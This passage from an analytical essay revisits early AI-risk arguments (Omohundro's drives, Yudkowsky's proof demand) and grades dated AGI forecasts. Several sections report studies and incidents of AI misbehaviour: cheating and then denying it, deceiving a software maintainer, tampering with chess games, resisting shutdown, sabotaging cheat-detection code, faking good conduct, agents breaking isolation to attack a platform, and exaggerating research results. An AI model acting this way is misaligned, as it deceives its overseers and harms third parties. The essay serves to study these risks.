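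None of them seems to have expected a machine to learn most of the concept by reading. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at eight bits each, stores 800 billion bits, and it learns those numbers from text in which people have argued about right and wrong in many settings. Hibbard was closer to right in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), where he called the institute "overly pessimistic about machines learning human values".

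Barnett is right that getting a model to identify human values turned out easier than Yudkowsky's 2008 post implied. But how well a model can identify human values tells us less than we might hope about how it will behave. After o3 cheated, METR asked it ten times whether it had done what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a more serious case in *Investigating Alignment Failures in AISI's Incident* (October 2026). In a July test of hacking ability, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model in some runs that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked the model about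 the attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

This is the gap Yudkowsky and Bensinger describe between knowing that something is wrong and refraining from it. But the model may not have believed what the researchers told it, since testers often make up such details. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations they believed were real.

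### Drives that nobody put there

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, thought that even a harmless goal could lead to trouble. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he writes that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have drives, which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". At the first AGI conference, in March 2008, he used the example of a chess-playing robot to explain why (transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009).

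A chess robot can't play once someone switches it off, so if it can foresee this, it will try to prevent it. More computers, energy and time would let it play better, so it will try to get them, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts. It will protect that goal, because a future version with a different one would play less chess. Improving its own program would help in every later game, so it will do that too, and will "treat any barriers as problems to solve".

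Omohundro also used economics to argue that such an AI would become more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off. An AI that examined its own design would find and remove flaws like this. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit in such ways must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of a single measure of how good outcomes are.

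However, the theorem doesn't specify the measure or show that an AI will examine itself in this way. Chess programs have played far better than any person for twenty years, but none has resisted being switched off, because none can represent anything beyond the board. Omohundro's argument was about systems that can predict the effects of their actions in the wider world. Audiences still disliked it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he remembers people standing up "red in the face". A post on the university blog Responsible Intelligent Systems, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), called the idea a fantasy in its title.

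Language models are trained on much more than chess. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told several of them to win against a strong chess program. Some reasoning models, unprompted, tampered with the game instead of playing it. In the trials that TIME reported in February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat 37% of the time.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) tested whether models would resist being switched off in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several models disabled the shutdown so that they could finish, even when told not to interfere, at rates of up to 97%. But two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), examined an earlier version of the test in *Self-Preservation or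 Instruction Ambiguity?* and found that the models they tried stopped resisting once the instructions clearly said that shutting down mattered more than finishing. This suggests that those models were trying to complete a task rather than to survive. Omohundro's robot has the same motive, and he had always said that designers could counteract the drives.

Other experiments have produced unwanted behaviour that Omohundro's reasoning does not explain. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a hidden security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some saying that AIs should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile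 answers to those questions.

The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but this time the user explained that it was for a computer security class. That model's answers showed almost no ill will, so the code itself was not the cause. Apparently the first model had learned to act like the kind of character who would secretly give someone dangerous code, and such characters behave badly in other ways too.

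These models made speeches much like the ones Yudkowsky had ruled out in *Creating Friendly AI*, though they did not strictly break his guarantee, because they weren't trying to exterminate anyone. He was right that resentment and a lust for power don't appear in source code by themselves, but he did not foresee that companies would build AIs by training them to imitate billions of pages written by people who have those feelings or who write stories about machines that do.

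*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) linked this problem to the gaming of rewards. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew cheating was possible. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also became more prone in tests to sabotage, deception and helping wrongdoers, none of which the training had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, which was meant to detect cheating, it tried to weaken that code 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to appear well behaved.

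Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Yudkowsky had warned in 2003 of an AI that seems safe until it is strong enough to act otherwise. The model's good behaviour in conversation was similarly misleading, though it may just have learned different habits for different settings.

The best remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. As with the flawed code, the harm came less from the cheating itself than from what it implied about the model's character.

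Omohundro's remark about barriers also fits an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated on a message board they had no permission to use. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief Independent Investigation of Agents' Behavior, Reasoning and Collaboration* (August 2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. They were trying to acquire information and access, as Omohundro had predicted, but to get a high score rather than to improve or preserve themselves.

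Unwanted behaviour appears without anyone asking for it, and Omohundro deserves credit for saying so when audiences were shouting at him. The evidence for his explanation is weaker. He thought the drives would follow from intelligence itself, whatever the design, but much of what these experiments found comes from the models' training text and rewards. If he is right, the drives should grow stronger as models become more capable, even when developers use better training data and rewards that are harder to game.

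### Proof before building

In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would help its makers correct their mistakes, with enough margin to survive faulty hardware and bad philosophy, but he did not demand a proof. In late 2002, as he recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he looked back at the AI he had planned in 1997 and realised the harm it could have done. By May 2004 he was asking for a proof. In a conversation that another member posted to SL4, he proposed to start from a precisely stated property that the AI must never lose. Its designers would prove by deduction that the AI, and every new version it made of itself, would have that property. A probable argument might not be enough for an AI that rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite had a 99.9% chance of preserving the AI's goals, the goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites.

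Legg doubted that such proofs were possible. According to Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, he once sketched an argument that nobody could prove a powerful AI friendly, but it was unsound. His *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves a related result about programs that learn to predict sequences of zeros and ones.

Legg measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any prediction program, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program gets every digit wrong, yet the sequence is hardly more complex than the program, because running the program and reversing each prediction produces it. A program that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

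If mathematicians could prove how powerful some very powerful predictor was, a short program could check every possible proof until it found this one, then run the predictor it described. The short program would be just as powerful but far simpler than the first result allows, which is a contradiction. So beyond a certain level, powerful predictors exist but no one can prove how powerful they are.

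Legg's obstacle limits proofs that an AI is capable, but it does not rule out proving that an AI is safe. For example, a program that only prints zeros is provably harmless. One of Nintil's readers suggested avoiding the obstacle by proving statements of the form "if this AI is powerful, then it is safe". Yudkowsky, quoted in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that anyone who calls Friendly AI impossible "dares to quantify over every possible mind design", including the minds of kind people.

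The practical objections were stronger. Goertzel summarised the institute's view as the "Scary Idea" that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself suddenly, with a bad outcome. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he said he had never found a clear argument for this and had to construct one himself. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* added that any AGI people could build would differ greatly from the idealised mathematics the proof covered. Legg, before he founded DeepMind, compared the plan to betting on a single, heavily constrained horse. He preferred to back several promising teams and drop the ones that made no progress.

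*A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2014) records an October 2013 discussion in which visitors asked Yudkowsky what his institute was working on and why. One of the sceptics was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Anthropic and its rivals went on to build the world's most capable AI systems without the kind of proof the institute was seeking.

AI has helped make mathematical proofs much easier to produce. But Yudkowsky's plan for a safety proof began with a precisely stated property to prove, and nobody can yet state precisely what it would mean for a model with billions of trained parameters to be good for people.

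Companies instead collect evidence from tests, monitoring and studying the insides of their models. METR assessed how strong such evidence was in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in High-Stakes Settings" Section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of their training or safeguards. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

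The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's demand for proof, which applied to AIs that nobody could stop or correct. But companies have shown that they can build very useful systems without such proof. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

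## How accurate the dated forecasts were

In March 2001 Randy Smith, a member of the Extropians list, asked for volunteers to search its archive for failed predictions. Greg Burch, vice president of the Extropy Institute, replied by grading some predictions he had put together himself three years earlier for the period from 2000 to 2015. Although most of that period was still to come, he thought he had been too optimistic about space technology, a little too cautious about computers and "spot-on" about medicine.

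Dated forecasts have been hard to grade, though they ought to be easier to grade than arguments about insights or secrecy. Graders have given one well-known forecaster scores of 7% and 86%, and some of the most interesting dates, for human-level AI around 2028, have not arrived yet.

### From 2025 to 2008

Yudkowsky gave several dates over five years, and his written reasons for them survive. In *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a letter he wrote in November 1996 at age 17, he assumed that the human brain performs 10^17 operations a second and that computers had reached 10^12. The gap is a factor of 100,000, or nearly 17 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, computers would close it in 25 years, near the end of 2021.

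Machines as able as human researchers would then take over the work. Each doubling would take them 18 months of their own time, but each would also double their thinking speed. The doublings would therefore take 18 months, then nine, then four and a half, and the endless series would total three years. That gives a date of late 2024, and he wrote "approximately 2025". He also told his correspondent that the arguments were "actually totally implausible".

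The hardware half of this forecast was fairly accurate. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^17 operations a second in 2018, about three years ahead of his schedule. Human-level AI did not arrive with that speed, and computing power had not become infinite by 2025.

In 1999 Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass people. By January 2001 he was saying 2008. Jim Fehlinger, another Extropian, remembered the date as first 2035, then 2025, and now a year when he would still be paying off his mortgage. Yudkowsky answered that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

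His main reason was his new seed AI design. He also cited his lower estimate of the brain's computing power, and faster progress than he had expected in nanotechnology, cognitive science and commercial AI.

That year, the Singularity Institute predicted that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later said that he had started with his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and widened it in both directions until a date outside the range seemed unlikely. By the end of 2020, neither the institute nor anyone else had built such an AI.

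Some of Yudkowsky's dates were targets, not forecasts. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he called 2010 a "target date" and explained why 2005 would be better. He once said he would have a reasonable chance of meeting a 2005 date if he were given $100 million a year. The writer Kevin Kelly nevertheless listed 2005 as Yudkowsky's prediction in a collection of Singularity dates, so anyone grading Yudkowsky from that collection would mark him wrong for a claim he had not quite made.

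Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and he now avoids naming years because he thinks doing so does more harm than good. It would be unfair to judge his present views by what he believed at 21, but his old dates are still evidence of how wrong people can be when they forecast confidently from what they know about their own project.

### Nanotechnology and longer lives

He made the same change to his forecast for nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In a 1999 essay quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he mentioned a graph of the smallest objects that engineers could manipulate, which would reach single atoms in about 2035 if the trend continued. He set the graph aside because researchers had already moved individual atoms with special microscopes, and guessed "no later than 2010". Both times he replaced a trend with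 a breakthrough that he thought was close, which made his forecast about two decades earlier.

Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, made a similar forecast. According to Yudkowsky, he was giving a date of about 2013 at the time. Elon University's collection of old predictions quotes him in a 1993 issue of Wired, where he expected trends in miniaturization to shrink devices to the size of molecules by around 2015, so that "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". A good phone in 2015 did about as much arithmetic as a few of the fastest supercomputers of 1993.

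In 1995, Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other Extropians estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-replicating machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither had happened by the end of 2026, so any forecast for 2026 or earlier was wrong. It is too early to judge forecasts for later years.

### Ninety-five dates for AI

A few quotable people may not represent everyone who made such forecasts. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute collected a larger sample by searching the literature back to the 1950s. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each dated prediction to a single year, the predictor's "median" date for AI.

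They found no difference between expert and non-expert forecasts. Experts contradicted one another as much as outsiders did, and their forecasts looked just like earlier ones that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala argue that this is to be expected, because people become good at judging things when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AI had ever found out. They also distinguish forecasts based on a causal model, in which the forecaster knows what produces the result, from those that extend a trend such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Many forecasts used neither and relied on the speaker's reputation.

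Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no sign of this in their data. The pattern did appear in a smaller set of predictions about a different technology. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013), recalls a 1993 talk by his former colleague Pattie Maes, who had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Every predictor had chosen the year they would turn 70. Yudkowsky's AI dates do not fit this pattern, since he will turn 70 in 2049.

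Their result is mainly that experts disagreed. They could not yet tell which experts would be right, because most of the recent dates were still in the future in 2012. One forecaster they cite, Hall, predicted in 2011 that AI would be replacing scientists and other professionals within a decade, which was too early. In a 2014 follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five well-known cases in detail and again found expert judgement about dates to be poor.

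The habit of saying "about twenty years" also makes it hard to tell which forecasters were skilled and which were lucky. If AGI arrives in 2030, everyone who said "15 to 25 years" between 2005 and 2015 will have been right, including people who were only repeating a forecast that others had been making, wrongly, since the 1950s.

### Is Kurzweil right 86% of the time, or 7%?

Ray Kurzweil is the most thoroughly graded forecaster close to this circle. He counted 127 of his own 147 predictions (86%) as correct, including 12 that he called "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two.

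In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to check 172 predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They used a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine volunteers judged 42% of the predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a website that gave points for good deeds, used the same list and scale but judged only 30% true or weakly true.

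Dan Luu, a programmer, put the accuracy at 7%. He graded the list of predictions that was on Wikipedia when a widely read article cited it for the 86% figure. His score isn't directly comparable with the volunteers' because they graded different predictions and he was a single, strict reader.

Graders also disagree about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true. Kurzweil scores 50% if these count as two predictions, even though his overall forecast about roads was wrong, and zero if they count as one. A forecaster could also earn three points for one idea by predicting faster chips in laptops, desktops and supercomputers.

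Vague predictions can be read generously, and Kurzweil reads his own more generously than strangers do. He may also overestimate how common some technologies are, while some volunteers may not know what is already on sale. A reader who defended him complained that nobody had said how many years late a prediction could be before it counted as wrong. His forecasts about solar power, for example, were off by two or three years.

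Even a reliable percentage would be hard to interpret. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, but Caplan mostly bets against other people's wild claims. Armstrong thought 30% was much better than chance for claims as specific as Kurzweil's, but admitted he had no good way to calculate what chance would be. One reader suggested having ordinary people say in advance which predictions they believed. Another offered to look for the copy of Kurzweil's book in which he had marked his agreement in the margins as a schoolboy.

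What a prediction is about probably matters more than the overall score. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than his original deadline.

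His forecasts about software have held up better. In 2020 a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* found that several of the predictions for 2019, about speech recognition, live captions and machine translation, had come true only in the previous few years. The reader also thought few people in 1999 would have taken seriously the idea of large neural networks in wide use. Kurzweil has consistently predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil had a longer and harder test in mind, but few people would now be very confident that he will be wrong.

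### Two dates near 2028

Moravec and Shane Legg are often credited with expecting human-level AI in about 2028 long before it was fashionable. Legg's date is clear, but readers disagree about Moravec's.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. He also wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028.

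In 2021 Yudkowsky treated 2010 as the date when Moravec had expected AI, and counted the forecast as a failure. Several readers checked Moravec's book and objected. Christiano thought the book implied a date between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Another reader found that Moravec's figure of 40 years referred to computing power on a personal computer, and that he gave machines 50 years to surpass people in every important way, which would mean 2038. The objectors seem to be right that 2010 was a date for hardware alone. Moravec expected researchers to make serious progress only once such hardware was cheap.

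He did not keep to 2028 either. In 1995, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he wrote that robots would surpass people "in about fifty years", after four generations of about a decade each. He expected the first generation of general-purpose robots to appear between 2000 and 2010. Companies sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners in that decade, but they did not sell a robot that could run programs for all kinds of physical work, as a personal computer does for data.

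His forecast dates for hardware were, if anything, too cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer for $5.2 million that exceeded 10 trillion operations a second. Graphics cards that cost less than $1,000 exceeded that speed in 2017. By then he had raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold, to 100 trillion operations a second, and a $2,000 card reached that in 2025.

Legg stated his forecast as a probability distribution, which was rare in this circle. At the end of 2011, he wrote on his blog that he was keeping his log-normal distribution for the arrival of human-level AGI, with a mode (the most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028. The mean is later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. If he measured from the time of the post, these figures imply a median of about 2027 and a 40% to 50% chance that AGI would exist by the end of 2026. He has said that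 he formed this view around 2001, after Kurzweil's book persuaded him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially.

At the end of 2026, the leading AI systems can do many kinds of intellectual work, but none can yet do the full range that people can. AGI in 2028 looks entirely possible, and many insiders expect it around then. Today's systems should astonish someone who thought AGI was a century away, but not surprise someone who believed Legg in 2011.

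The wider field expected AGI much later than Legg did. AIMultiple, an industry research firm, reviewed 11 surveys of more than 6,000 AI researchers and other experts, and reports that most of them put a 50% chance of AGI between 2047 and 2061. Legg's date was therefore bold, and if it turns out to be right, he will have earned far more credit than someone who agreed with the majority.

### AI specialists and superforecasters

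The fairest way to compare insiders with outsiders is to ask both groups for probabilities on the same questions and wait for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in June 2022. The participants included specialists in AI and other risks, as well as superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests on many subjects. They worked alone at first and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another.

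In September 2025 the institute scored the questions whose answers were known by then. Four were about AI. Three of these were about scores on well-known tests: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

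| What happened by mid-2025 | Probability from AI specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the specialists did better on all four questions. On the Olympiad question, they gave the true outcome almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are closer to one or two independent tests, because anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all of them. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions, which would favour the specialists by a factor of about 65, therefore greatly overstates their advantage.

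The specialists' advantage was also limited to their own subject. Across all the settled questions, which included topics such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found little connection between people's short-term accuracy and how much long-term danger they expected. All four AI questions happened to turn out on the fast side, which favours specialists who always expect fast progress over cautious outsiders. Such specialists would lose to the outsiders in a slow period, as AI researchers of the 1960s would have done.

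The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public about the pace of progress. Comparing their answers over several years should make it possible to distinguish skill from general optimism.

### Did the right driver lead to a better date?

If compute contributed more than insight to today's AI, we might expect forecasters who tracked compute to have given more accurate dates. The few forecasts that state their reasons suggest that they did.

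| Who, and when | What the date rested on | Date | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Price of computing power | About 2028, on one reading | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Mainly improving hardware | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Speed of the best computers | About 2025 | Missed, perhaps narrowly |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His own design for a seed AI | 2008 or 2010, by 2020 at the latest | Missed |
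| Goertzel, 2002 | His own design for Novamente | A finished system in 3–5 years | Missed |
| Legg, 2011 | Growth of computing power and data | 2025–2028, with a wide spread | Open |

Yudkowsky is the most useful case because he made both kinds of forecast about the same goal within five years. He got 2025 by extending a hardware trend and 2008 by relying on an insight of his own. Relying on his own insight made his date worse by at least 17 years.

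The hardware forecasters had some luck, however. If computing power doubles every 18 months, each tenfold increase in the estimate of the brain's power delays the forecast date by five years. Yudkowsky's 1996 estimate was 10,000 times Moravec's 1988 estimate, which should put their dates 20 years apart. Their dates were only three years apart because Yudkowsky predicted when the world's best computers would reach his estimate, while Moravec predicted when a $1,000 computer would reach his. Neither had a strong reason for choosing one kind of computer over the other.

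*Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, an article on Kurzweil's website, put human-equivalent computing power anywhere between 10 and 10,000 trillion operations a second. It concluded that AI with clever algorithms would be viable in the 2010s and a brute-force version in the 2020s, which is a fair description of what happened. The article also expected $1,000 to buy 1,000 trillion operations a second by 2020, but a graphics card at about that price performed roughly 30 trillion in ordinary arithmetic. The timing was still about right even though the hardware was about 30 times slower than expected, partly because companies were willing to spend far more than $1,000.

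Forecasting from hardware trends may have helped mainly by ruling out very early dates. Nobody could read Moravec's curves as putting a human brain's worth of computing on a desktop in 2008, but a forecaster who was waiting for an insight could expect it at any time. Extrapolating trends still led to large errors in other subjects. Kurzweil also expected exponential growth in medicine and was badly wrong, and Drexler's trends in miniaturization gave a date that was much too early.

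Six forecasts from five people are also a very small sample, and they are not independent, since Legg took his starting point from Kurzweil and almost everyone was looking at the same chart of chip speeds. Only Legg gave a full set of probabilities. The forecasts also concern different events, since Moravec wrote about robots, Vinge about the Singularity, and Legg about human-level AGI. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) repeated his 1993 statement that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. A forecast with a 25-year range deserves little credit if it proves right, but this one can be checked by the end of 2030, as can the forecasts for 2028 and Kurzweil's for 2029.

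## How much weight to give insider forecasts now

Shane Legg, whose 2011 forecast still looks plausible, made a bolder one on 25 November 2026. He put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, a lower bar than matching the best experts.

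Legg's 2011 forecast gives little support to his new one. Someone who still believed the 2011 curve, and had seen no AGI by the end of 2026, would put the chance of it arriving in 2027 at only about one in eight. The rest of Legg's 65% must come from what he has learned since 2011, or from the less demanding definition of AGI.

Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, which means late 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that earlier in 2026 he was saying three to five years, though news outlets disagree about his previous figures. Hassabis defines AGI more demandingly than Legg does, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can work out general relativity, which Yudkowsky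 used in 1998 as an example of a large insight.

The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

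These dates have moved a good deal within a year. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved his middle estimate for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident". Kokotajlo expected the superhuman researcher sooner than his colleagues did, but still gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. Three months later, all of them expected it in 2027.

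A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence has no reason to expect their next revision to go one way rather than the other. Three revisions in the same direction are a weak sign that the group had been reacting too slowly, since three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that many forecasters should have moved months earlier, though he also worries that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

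### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The AI Futures Project changed its dates mainly because of one measurement. From August to October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team examined the company's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it.

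On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, so Lifland and colleagues treat AI as having made progress 1.7 times faster. In August, the forecast chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Lifland and colleagues point out that speeding up progress 1.7 times means more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a gain in labour alone usually speeds up progress by less.

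The factor of two is uncertain. It could be from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of that smaller speed-up too, its contribution is 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3. That would have surprised the group much less and would justify a much smaller change of date.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of this material also had several plausible interpretations. Readers are still better off than the Extropians were in 1998, when Yudkowsky told them that the valid reasons for his view required technical knowledge. An outside group has now seen the private evidence and described how much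 its conclusions depend on that evidence.

METR has also criticized weaker evidence of the same kind. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey about the usefulness of AI provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. By November, METR thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

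Speeding up programming doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. Suppose a researcher spends five hours of a ten-hour project writing code and five hours on everything else. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project still takes about 5.6 hours, which is only 1.8 times faster overall. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Thomas Kwa, who studies these speed-ups at METR, and his readers discuss such limits. One reader reports testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. The limit is weaker if researchers can change how they work, for example by running many easy experiments instead of thinking carefully. Kwa's colleagues also disagree with some of his assumptions.

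Google DeepMind's accounts seem to conflict. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment. But on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

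Both statements could be true. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and such help can be important without making progress faster than before. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, as Hanson argued in 1998, a company may need AI's help just to keep its old pace. The October report was based on a measured trend, so it deserves more weight on speed than a remark in an interview.

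Tests of separate research skills also give mixed results. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments and interpret the results for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task among 24 recruited experts. Its advantage was in judging what to try next, often called research taste, which many people had expected AI to lack for longer. This kind of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

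Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method. In an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

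So AI seems better at choosing experiments than at inventing methods. How much this matters depends on where future progress comes from. A few ideas, such as the Transformer, produced most of the measured gain in algorithms up to 2023, and an AI that can't invent such ideas would not have sped up that progress much. But researchers improved their training data largely by trying things and keeping what worked, and an AI that chooses experiments well could do a lot of that. There is good evidence that AI already helps a great deal and probably speeds up at least one leading company, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up will keep growing until AI replaces the researchers in 2027.

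### Garfinkel's case against extra deference

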